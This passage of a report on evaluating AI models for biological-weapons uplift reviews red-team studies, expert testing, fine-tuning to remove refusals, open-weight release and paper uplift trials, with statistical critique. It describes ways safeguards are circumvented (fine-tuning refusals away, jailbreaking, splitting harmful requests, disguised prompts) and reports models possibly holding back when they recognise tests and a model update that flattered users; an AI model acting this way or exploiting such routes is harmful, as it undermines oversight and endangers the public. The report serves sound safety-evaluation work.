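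Casagrande said that red-teaming alone could not show whether the information would be enough to enable an attack, or whether a search engine or library would have been just as useful. Answering that requires a comparison group.

### RAND's red-team study

The red teams in RAND's study were people acting as attackers, not specialists probing a model, so the study was also an early uplift trial, done on paper. Mouton and colleagues wrote four fictional scenarios and assigned three teams of three people to each. They randomly chose one team to use only the internet, while the other two also had one of two language models available in the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person. The researchers suggested that every team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone used to language models.

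Plans written with a model scored 3.30 on average, compared with 3.52 for plans written without one. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), and no plan scored in the satisfactory range. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not help with planning a biological attack.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak because the main comparison included only 12 plans. The 95 per cent interval calculated from the published scores puts the effect of having a model between about 1.2 points worse and about 0.8 points better. An improvement of 0.8 points would have raised the average from 3.5 to 4.3, which some people would consider serious.

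Results from the study's extra teams suggest that a team's members mattered more than its access to a model. Two teams with relevant operational experience, but little knowledge of biology or language models, finished last and third from last of 15, even though they had a model. A team skilled at jailbreaking got the highest score, 5.24. However, only four experts graded its plan, which was left out of the meeting that lowered the other scores by more than half a point. With the same deduction, the team would have come second. Its chat logs also suggest that the team did well by reading published research closely rather than by using the model.

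Refusals also affected the result. One model declined so many detailed questions that its teams went back to searching the internet, so the study measured that model's safeguards as much as its knowledge. The other model refused less often, but its answers needed checking. One team was pleased with it and felt they had got the information they needed, but their plan scored lowest of the 12. An uplift study that relied on asking people whether the model had helped would have misjudged this team.

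Casagrande, whose firm worked on the study with RAND, gave a more worrying early account of its results. He told the Senate forum in December 2023 that teams with a model had planned the operational side of an attack significantly better, though not the scientific side. He called the finding preliminary because there were so few teams. In the final report, teams with one of the two models matched or beat the internet-only team on operations in all four scenarios, while teams with the other model did worse in two. Each scenario had only one team per condition, so a single unusual team could change the conclusion.

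Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that people should treat RAND's study, and another from around the same time, less as definitive findings than as guidance for designing better research. That seems fair, and Mouton and colleagues themselves wanted to repeat the work with more models and more researchers.

A year later, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. RAND published this paper as well, but the two don't directly contradict each other, because Brent and McKelvey wrote about newer models and argued from examples. Examples can show what a model can explain, but not whether people do better with it than without it.

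### Outside testers in 2026

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 describes two new ways of using outside specialists. In one, Sequitur Research's simulated laboratory project, the specialists do their work beforehand by setting up the simulation. According to the description Turner quotes, the model also had to design a way of checking its own first results. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, so a good result would be more relevant to a well-funded team than to a novice with improvised equipment. Without an agreed warning score, experts still have to decide what any result means.

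The other was the trial run with two pandemic experts, who judged the model weak at producing ideas for new threats. OpenAI published that overall verdict but withheld the specific findings from everyone outside the testing group because they could draw attention to harmful ideas. The secrecy is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't judge how hard the experts tried or what they would have counted as success.

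SecureBio combines open-ended questioning with benchmarks. For its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, employees with expertise in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics questioned a version that did not refuse requests. OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full ability, but SecureBio chose its own methods. The testers reported "meaningful expert uplift" on tasks that could serve peaceful or harmful ends, but found that a person still had to supply the judgement and perspective the model lacked.

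The same model had outscored every expert on the knowledge benchmarks, so the testers found a weakness in conversation that its scores didn't show. The finding of uplift is less secure because it is the testers' impression of how much the model would help people like them, and there was no comparison group working without it. SecureBio's virologists also questioned GPT-6.2 Astra, during an assessment that allowed only 18 days from first access to final report.

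### Why suitable experts are scarce

A good red-teamer needs detailed knowledge of biology, some understanding of how attackers work and enough practice with language models to get past poor answers. Few people have all three. RAND spread these skills across teams of three, and even then some members knew little about past biological weapons programmes.

The same few organisations are therefore involved in many of the tests. SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, led the work on *ABC-Bench* and collected the expert scores for it. It also questions OpenAI's models by hand before release. Gryphon Scientific red-teamed for Anthropic, worked with RAND on its study and helped to write marking rules for OpenAI. This is efficient, since these groups already know the subject and have the developers' trust. But if one of them has a mistaken idea of how an attack would unfold, the mistake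 could end up in several tests that look independent.

Some of the relevant knowledge is also secret. Mouton and colleagues used no classified information and did not require security clearances, which made it easier to recruit people and publish the results. However, a study without classified information can't compare a model's answers with everything governments know. People with clearances could make that comparison, but they couldn't freely share it with a company or its readers.

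Even when testing involves no classified material, a developer has to find people it can trust with a model that doesn't refuse, and give them a secure place to use it. Anthropic built an interface for its experts in 2023, and OpenAI had its two pandemic specialists work in a controlled environment. The developer also has to arrange contracts and security checks before the experts can start. If it begins looking for experts only when the model is finished, it will use up much of its testing time.

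A February 2026 post published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, draws on experience of running a large laboratory trial with novices. It argues that teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices, and that success is harder to define when they do new research instead of following established procedures. Research that could serve harmful ends also needs closer oversight. These difficulties apply to the higher thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic, which concern novel weapons.

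The post identifies a shortage of talent, especially of people who can run trials well, as the main obstacle to more trials, rather than a shortage of money. The pay in the ABC-Bench baseline is consistent with this. At $200 each, ten times as many submissions would have cost about $70,000 in pay. However, those participants were biologists who could program, so their rate is a poor guide to what it would take to hire someone who could assess a plan for a novel weapon.

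### Could models replace the experts?

Models now outscore specialists on many biology tests, which is one argument for using them as graders and red-teamers too. They can also process thousands of answers without fatigue, and using them avoids bringing experts together for a two-day meeting. The case is strongest where experts have already written detailed marking rules, so that the model only has to check whether an answer contains certain points. OpenAI used its automatic marker in this way.

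High agreement with experts would not be enough to show that such a marker works. In the bacterial pilot, for example, about 10 per cent of answers reached the lower warning level, so a marker that never gave a warning would have agreed with the specialists on about 90 per cent of answers while missing every answer that reached that level. At the higher warning level, which 1 per cent of answers reached, the same marker would have agreed on 99 per cent. A developer should therefore report how many of the dangerous answers its marker catches and how many harmless ones it flags.

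It should also report how often the experts agree with one another. If two specialists regularly differ by a point, nobody can expect a model to match either of them more closely. RAND's graders changed their scores after talking to one another, so a model could agree well with their first scores and poorly with their final ones, or the reverse. When a single expert does the checking, as at OpenAI, nobody can tell whether a disagreement comes from the marker's mistake or the expert's idiosyncrasy.

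A language model used as a grader may also be wrong about the same things as the model it grades. If both learned the same false claim from the same papers, the grader will accept that claim when it appears in an answer. The grader may also approve a plan that would fail or mark down an unusual one that would work.

Replacing red-teamers looks harder still. Mouton and colleagues argued against automating the work because real attackers have been inventive, and a fixed procedure prepares testers only for the threats they already expect. The latest evidence still favours people for the most open-ended work, although language models have improved since then and can vary their questions in ways that a fixed script cannot. SecureBio's staff found that GPT-5.6 Sol lacked judgement, and the two pandemic experts found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at thinking of new threats. A model with those weaknesses would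 be a poor substitute for expert red-teamers, but it could still try thousands of variations on an approach that an expert had suggested.

A model may also refuse to act as a grader. On one of the tasks in *ABC-Bench*, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused on every attempt, even though the team had worded the request to hide its purpose. A model that refuses to do such work may also refuse to grade it. A developer can instead use a helpful-only model, an internal version that does not refuse requests. Outside groups have to persuade the developer to give them access to one, or else use an open-weight model that may know less biology.

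## Fine-tuning a model to see its full ability

Developers make helpful-only models mainly for testing, because the public version's score on dangerous questions depends on both its refusal rate and its knowledge. Refusal rates vary widely between models, while knowledge of biology may vary much less. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models, whose results on requests that a model should decline ranged over more than 90 percentage points.

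In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. The released version scored zero on one test of long written answers because it refused to answer. After Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model further for *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, it beat the expert baseline of about 20 per cent. Anyone relying on the first score would have badly underestimated what people could get from the model.

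### Why a test score is a lower bound

Refusals are only one reason for a low score. The model may lack a tool that a real user would have, and OpenAI had already found that web access substantially raises scores on its biology tests. The tester may also write poor prompts or leave out information that a user would supply. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* concludes that scores are typically lower bounds on a model's ability, because a motivated user with time and resources can probably get more out of it than a standard test does.

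Scores can also be too high, for instance if the training text contained the answers. But a developer who wants to rule out danger should worry more about scores that are too low. SecureBio argues that wrongly clearing a dangerous model is far worse than wrongly suspecting a harmless one.

A model may also recognise that it is taking a test and hold back. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, across 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, recognition of tests grows predictably with size. A model that recognises a test will not necessarily hold back, but it is harder to assume that it would give a real user the same answers. Many current models are several times larger than any in that study, so applying its trend to them is an extrapolation.

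### Removing refusals and raising ability

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on chosen data or tasks. Unlike better tools and prompts, it changes the model itself. Developers can use it to remove refusals, which produces a helpful-only model that has roughly the same knowledge as the public version. They can also use it to make the model better at a particular field, such as biology.

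Removing refusals is the easier of the two. Wallace and colleagues brought gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero while maintaining its scores on general tests. Others have done the same to many open-weight models and published them as "uncensored" versions.

Helpful-only versions are also useful to developers of closed models, which stay on the company's own computers, because safeguards sometimes fail. A user may find a jailbreak, or split a harmful request into parts that each look harmless. Wallace and colleagues therefore used a helpful-only version of o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, to estimate the most that an attacker could get from o3 by such methods. The better a helpful-only model does, the more a failure of the safeguards matters.

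Testing a helpful-only model doesn't show what specialist training could add. This gap is smaller for a closed model, because the company decides who may train it and can monitor what they do. Anyone with enough computing power and skill can train an open-weight model without the developer knowing.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to close that gap before it released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong training infrastructure, skill in machine learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. The budget is an assumption about the attacker, not a figure for what the study cost.

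The team used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods on a checkpoint of the model saved shortly before training ended. They removed its refusals and trained it, with web access, to do better on biological tasks. They then compared the tuned model with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold, and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

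| Test | Tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge | One point higher | Comparable with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| Troubleshooting laboratory work | Lower | Higher, by a statistically significant margin |
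| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access |

Overall, the tuned model performed worse than o3 and matched or slightly outperformed the best open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the tuned model did not reach High, and the company released the gpt-oss weights.

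Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web access. The model still fell well short of experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the team had aimed some of the training at that weakness. On the multiple-choice test, taking the model's most common answer over several attempts didn't help either. For gpt-oss, a helpful-only version with web access would have been a fair approximation of the worst case OpenAI could produce, but a developer can't know whether this is true of a new model without trying further training.

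The study also needed new test material. For the troubleshooting test, specialists with doctorates wrote up more than 100 protocols that they had used and that could not be found online. The team kept 52 of these, and 12 other specialists took the test to provide a baseline. The test has one question per protocol, so a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Comparisons between models are more precise because all the models answer the same questions, but small differences still mean little.

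### How much the result can bear

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from them. This strengthens their main conclusion, because with the same training the rivals would probably have come closer to gpt-oss or overtaken it, and gpt-oss would have added even less to what was already available. But the study provides little evidence about how dangerous the rivals could become.

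SecureBio's outside tests compared gpt-oss with only one of the three rivals, DeepSeek R1-0528, because Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis.

OpenAI may also have failed to bring out the model's full ability. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their specialist dataset was fairly small and didn't cover some skills, and that the software around the model was simple. A serious attempt to find the worst case raises the lower bound on what the model can do, but a better-equipped attacker might still get more out of it.

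METR (2025) reviewed the method before release, under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. METR says the process did not change its conclusions, though OpenAI had it remove a reference to an earlier draft. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. The first results METR saw came from o4-mini, another OpenAI model on which the company had tried out the method.

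METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counts nine as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. Several concerned the test of finding errors in protocols, which mattered more than the other three biology tests because it was the only one on which o3 hadn't already beaten the expert baseline. An earlier version of this test overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again.

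METR still objected that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. The company replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can see that the tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how far either model was from those thresholds. METR also points out that the study left out actors with more resources than the imagined attacker. A biology start-up, for example, might retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and publish the new weights.

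### Open-weight models since gpt-oss

The gpt-oss study was reassuring largely because the model trailed o3. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since. By November 2025 they were less than a year behind the leading closed models, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, and the gap had been shrinking. OpenAI first treated a product as High in biology in July 2025. If biology followed the general pattern, open-weight models would have reached a similar level by about July 2026.

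General tests from that month suggest this is plausible but don't settle it. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, with several others. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents working through a command line, the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2 scored 82.7 per cent, compared with 84.6 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 89.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap was wider on a test of factual recall, where the best open-weight model scored 57 per cent and the three closed models scored between 68 and 77. Factual recall may be the better guide to ability in biology, because much of the subject consists of particular findings that a model has to have read.

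More American releases followed in October. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that Meta released Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, a day before Reflection AI released Beam, with 501 billion. By their developers' own figures, neither matched the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench. Chinese developers' testing before release therefore matters a great deal, because some of the strongest open-weight models are theirs.

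### Why release makes the worst case matter more

A company that finds a problem in a closed model can change the model or withdraw it. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Users can also switch off any filter that comes with an open-weight model, and so far researchers have found no reliable way to stop them from training its refusals away.

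The AI safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It calls testing under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release" and argues that a developer should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get from it after further training. A closed model can be judged with its safeguards in place.

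Few people have the money or skill to retrain a very large model, but Tse and colleagues defend this standard because only one group needs to do it. They describe four kinds of user, from ordinary people who change nothing to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's own. Once a capable group has removed the safeguards and published the altered model, ordinary users can download it. A test designed only around an unskilled attacker working alone would miss this risk.

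For the same reason, they recommend lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. They would allow full release only if the risk remained broadly acceptable for altered versions as well as the original. They also say that ordinary tests give a lower bound on worst-case behaviour, while simulated attacks give a tighter upper bound. The upper bound holds only if no real attacker does better than the testers.

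### Who reports such tests

Few developers fine-tune their models to test their full ability. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models describe no tests of altered versions. At the time of writing, they knew of only one such model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) looks more broadly at how developers evaluate these models. It proposes four approaches suited to open weights and reviews 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. Casper worked on both papers, so they are not fully independent. Some developers may also have run tests that they never published, which outsiders can't credit.

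Thinking Machines, which released Inkling in July 2026, is a clear exception. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company fine-tuned Inkling and a smaller version to comply with harmful requests, then tested both for dangerous capabilities. The company found no new uplift and judged the altered models comparable to existing open-weight ones. FAR.AI, an outside organisation, separately tested for dangerous biological, chemical and cyber capabilities.

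The company describes removing refusals but, unlike OpenAI, doesn't describe training the models to be better at biology. It also uses "uplift" loosely, since the tests involved only the models, not people using them. Neither of its documents gives the biology scores, so readers can't tell how close the result was.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Tse and colleagues write that the company first let vetted security partners examine the model, then widened access through its own service, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. They report no worst-case fine-tuning test among those evaluations. A staged release gives testers time to find problems, but they can't learn from it what someone with the weights could train the model to do.

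OpenAI and Thinking Machines both justified release partly by comparing their models with open-weight models that people could already download. The comparison is reasonable for a single release, because a model that adds nothing to what attackers already have does little further harm. But it can miss small increases that add up over many releases. If ten models in a row each score two points higher than the last, no single release looks significant, but together they raise the score by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues recognised this and urged developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well.

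### Why each new base model needs its own test

A fine-tuning result applies to the model the testers started from. The gains on gpt-oss were modest, but it had already had extensive training of a similar kind, and Wallace and colleagues did not expect more to change it dramatically. A model with less of that training might improve more. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models, so a reassuring result for a small model may not hold for a larger successor.

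They advise developers to test the affected parts again after any material change to the training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release. A new base model usually changes several of these at once. Developers can reuse some of the earlier work, including the specialist data, the marking rules and what they learned from earlier problems, but they have to repeat the training and the tests. OpenAI tried its method on o4-mini first and still had to repeat it on gpt-oss to learn anything definite about that model.

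One training run is also not enough to establish a worst case, because the outcome depends on many choices, and safeguards that survive one kind of alteration can fail against another. Casper and colleagues say that exhaustive testing would take too much computing power, and that researchers don't yet know which attacks a developer must try and which are redundant. Even OpenAI, with its own training systems and staff, lacked the capacity to give every model in its comparison the same treatment as gpt-oss.

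## Trials on paper: can people plan better with a model?

Tests of a model on its own, even one fine-tuned to show its full ability, leave out the person who would use it. That person might ask good follow-up questions and catch the model's mistakes, or might misread a correct answer. An uplift trial on paper includes the user without the expense of a laboratory, because participants do planning or computer work and specialists can grade their answers.

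### Setting up a trial

Researchers should randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, and graders should not know which group an answer came from. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that people with a model write longer answers with more step-by-step lists, so graders may still be able to guess. Participants will always know whether they have a chatbot, and their expectations may affect how well they do.

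That study, by researchers mostly at SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, is one of four that show how much trial designs differ. The others are OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a planning trial that Anthropic reported when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and a small trial in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

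| Model tested | Participants | Compared with | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students | Internet only | Five hours for five tasks |
| Claude Opus 4 | Contractors in groups of 8 to 10 | Internet only | Up to two days for one plan |
| Several leading models | 57 novices | Internet only | 1.5 to 13 hours for each task |
| Beam | 20 people without a scientific education | Kimi K3, another model | Five hours for one plan |

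Security takes up much of the effort. OpenAI accepted only US citizens and permanent residents who had passed a criminal background check. Everyone signed a confidentiality agreement and was trained to handle sensitive information. The experts who had a model used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so the whole expert group worked at a secure site, without phones, while a proctor watched their screens. OpenAI looked for ways to cut costs but found most of them unavoidable, because it could not relax the security and a thorough test takes many people many hours.

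The trial can create an information hazard. Participants learn about biological threats by researching them for hours, and each repetition of the trial adds more people with this knowledge. OpenAI therefore limited the number of participants and gave each of its five tasks a different subject, so that nobody could combine the answers into one plan. Using separate subjects is safer but makes the test less realistic, because an attacker's steps would have to fit together.

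### What a hundred participants could detect

OpenAI's study is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 is several generations old. OpenAI believed the study was the largest of its kind at the time. Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat. One of its experts scored the answers on scales of one to ten for accuracy, completeness and other qualities. A second expert confirmed the scores, and an automated grader checked them again.

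Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts with only the internet, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Their completeness scores were higher by 0.82 and 0.41 points, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. Each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive, so the correction requires stronger evidence for each one. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

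The study could easily have missed a real effect, because each of its four groups had only 25 people. With the kind of test OpenAI used, an effect would need to be about 0.7 standard deviations to have an 80 per cent chance of detection, and larger still after the correction. (The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average.) OpenAI acknowledged that it could detect only very large effects. It also argued that the usual standards of significance suit this problem badly, because they are meant to prevent false alarms, and in a safety test missing a danger may do far more harm than a false alarm.

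GPT-4 seems to have helped experts more than students, but the two groups used different versions of it. The students had the ordinary version and spent some time trying to get round its refusals. About 10 per cent of their conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1 per cent of the experts'. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, so the company declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general.

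### How much 2.53 times means

Anthropic gave its participants one larger task, writing a complete plan for acquiring a bioweapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average. People who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 per cent, which Anthropic reports as 2.53 times the control score. The ratio was 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, and 1.53 for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7.

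Anthropic considered the risk acceptable if the improvement was 2.8 times or less. Opus 4's result was below that limit, but the company judged it too close to rule out danger, which was one reason for the extra safeguards.

That caution was justified, because groups of eight to ten people are too small to distinguish a ratio of 2.53 from one of 2.8. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 points for both averages but doesn't say what kind of margin. If it is a standard deviation, and each group had nine people, an approximate 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from 1.8 to 3.6. If it is a standard error, the interval runs from 0.8 to 7.6, and the trial would not have established that the model helped.

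Ratios also magnify the effect of chance in the control group's scores. If one person in a control group of ten had scored 50 percentage points lower, the control average would have been 20 per cent instead of 25. That would have raised the uplift to 3.15 times, above Anthropic's threshold, with no change in the model.

The upper threshold is harder to interpret. Besides the fivefold gain that Ho and Berg questioned, Anthropic would have accepted a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8 as a sign of significant additional risk. If this means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible, because the control group's score of 25 per cent allowed a gain of at most 75. If it means a score of 80 per cent, the Opus 4 group was 17 points short.

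All participants made critical errors, so even the higher-scoring plans, which were more complete, would not have worked. Anthropic also called trials on paper "substantially weaker proxies" for real attacks. Few companies had published anything comparable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial, so it evidently did not count OpenAI's GPT-4 study.

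### People with models, and models without people

The trial by Zhang and colleagues was broader but less like planning an attack. It used eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and *ABC-Bench*. Ten participants, mostly from fields such as English and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months for $28 an hour. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds, could program, and typically did one long coding task each for $50 an hour. Participants with models could use several, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

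The main result was that novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of being right that novices without them had, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Odds compare right answers with wrong ones, so someone who is right 5 times in 100 has odds of 5 to 95. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5 per cent without a model and just over 17 per cent with one, so novices with models were right about 3.4 times as often. This is a large effect, and the interval is well above an odds ratio of 1, which would mean no effect.

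The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* described this as making success "almost five times more likely", but that is roughly true only if success without a model is very rare. If one person in ten would succeed unaided, 4.7 times the odds means that about one in three succeeds with a model. If half would succeed unaided, about 82 per cent succeed with a model, which is only 1.6 times as many.

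In Zhang and colleagues' study, people with models did better than the control group on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test they averaged 27.7 per cent, against 5.1 per cent for the control group and 22.2 per cent for expert virologists. They beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The comparison with experts favours the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to an hour and a half on the virology test.

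The exception was a long virology task, on which the control group scored 58 per cent and the group with models scored 53 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had given everyone a published paper central to the task. They suspect this removed much of the advantage of having a model, since nobody had to search for the method.

The design has some weaknesses. The ten people who answered written questions alternated between working with and without a model, which controls for differences in ability, but the order was fixed rather than random. People in the control group could have secretly used a chatbot, although the researchers thought this unlikely because most of the people doing written tasks were on-site staff, paid by the hour with no bonus for high scores. Without a bonus, they also had less reason to persist than a determined attacker would.

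Models alone often scored higher than the people using them. On a multiple-answer test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49 per cent and novices with models scored 25 per cent. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general test, on which novices with models scored 28 per cent and the best model alone scored 21 per cent. But a few participants had found questions from that test online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

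A benchmark can therefore overstate how much a model would help a novice today, while a trial can understate how much the same model might help more practised users. This is partly because novices struggle to recognise a good answer. Even when participants with models were completely certain, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent for equally certain people in the control group.

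Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 per cent of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from what people happened to mention in their comments. The percentages also fit a total of 77, but the study had only 57 participants, so Zhang and colleagues may have counted some people more than once.

### The internet or another model

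Anthropic chose the internet as the baseline for its acquisition trials because it wanted the most easily accessible alternative to Claude. For many people in 2026, that alternative is another language model. Web searches now often include an AI summary too, and Zhang and colleagues had to tell their control group to use a version of Google's results without one. An internet-only control group is still useful, but it increasingly differs from how people look for information.

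The right control group depends on the question being asked. Suppose people score 20 points with the internet alone, 50 with a model that anyone can already download, and 52 with a new model. The new model's total uplift is 32 points, but it adds only 2 over the older model. A company that wants to know whether its model is dangerous enough to need safeguards should look at the 32 points. The 2 points matter for deciding whether releasing the new model would make the world more dangerous, provided that attackers can use the older one. That is a reasonable assumption if the older model is open-weight, but not if it is a closed model that would refuse to help them.

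Reflection AI chose to measure added risk by comparing Beam, its first open-weight model, with Kimi K3, another open-weight model. The trial had no internet-only group. Ten people used each model, and the models had false names so that participants did not know which one they were using. They could use no other resources. Nemesys Insights and two outside specialists designed the marking scheme, which covered 14 elements of a successful plan.

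Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one Kimi user scored 56, and without that person the Kimi average would have been about 1.1. Reflection AI says the result is not statistically significant. A task on which nearly everyone scores zero is too hard to show much about how two models differ.

Reflection AI nevertheless concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. The zeros are some evidence for this, since people who score nothing with a model can hardly have gained much from it. But the score of 56 casts doubt on the conclusion. When one user in a sample of ten does that well, the true share among similar users could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. There was also no internet-only group, so we can't tell whether Kimi K3 raised that person's score. An attack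 needs only one capable person, so the highest scores may matter more than the median.

Refusals may also have lowered Beam's score. In a separate test using *BioTIER*, Beam refused about 65 per cent of high-risk requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 36 per cent. Reflection AI says it used a pre-launch version of Beam in the trial, but does not mention removing the model's refusals, which an attacker could do.

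A trial can include both kinds of control group. In an April 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol. Six had only the internet, ten had the older Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview without safeguards. Graders looked for 18 possible errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

People who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, compared with 6.6 for those who used Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group's protocols were also significantly better than those of the internet-only group. Without a human partner, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 errors over five attempts.

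Results from separate trials are harder to compare. In an earlier trial, people using Claude Opus 4.5 made 5.6 errors on average, fewer than the later group made with Opus 4.6. But the earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the later group had three days. Anthropic warns that such differences in conditions may have affected the scores, so the newer model may not have been worse. To measure added risk, a developer therefore needs to test the old model again alongside the new one, which means recruiting more people.

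### From a plan to the bench

The main objection to all these trials is that a good plan may not work in the laboratory. None of the participants had to obtain materials, handle them or work out why an experiment had failed. Anthropic says that even a perfect score in its Mythos Preview trial would leave a significant gap between writing the protocol and carrying it out.

Ho and Berg discuss two versions of this objection. One is that biological work depends on tacit knowledge, especially physical skill, which a written test cannot measure. The other is that an attacker would need a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up without being noticed. Ho and Berg take both seriously but suspect that sceptics exaggerate the importance of physical skill, since expert virologists do not seem to rank it far above other obstacles. They also point out that many people already have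 access to laboratories.

The UK AI Security Institute scores written protocols for feasibility on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that something essential is missing. To check the scale, it had a selection of the protocols tested in a laboratory. The results are good evidence that a high score can identify a protocol that works, but they do not show that the novices who write such protocols could carry them out.

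A bad plan, like a failed benchmark, is easier to interpret, because someone who cannot produce a workable plan with a model's help is unlikely to carry out an attack that depends on such a plan. The Mythos Preview trial was therefore somewhat reassuring. The best protocol still contained two fatal errors, and the group averaged 4.3. Anthropic would have been concerned by an average below 1.8.

A bad plan is reassuring only if the participants had a fair chance to write a good one. Reflection AI's participants had five hours and no internet access. An attacker could take months, consult several models and ask for help after each failed experiment, and so could correct errors that ruined early drafts. More time would not always help. Only two of OpenAI's 100 participants failed to finish in the five hours allowed, and the typical participant needed about three. But those tasks were short and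 separate, and participants could not try out their answers and learn from the results.

Developers now rely on participants' failures to rule out more serious dangers. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 remained below its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that most of Anthropic's case for the next version depended on the model's failure to provide good judgement and expert-level ideas when people tested it. If participants start to produce plans without fatal errors, that case will no longer hold, and a developer will need laboratory evidence, such as the research group Active Site's trial with novices.

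## Trials in a real laboratory

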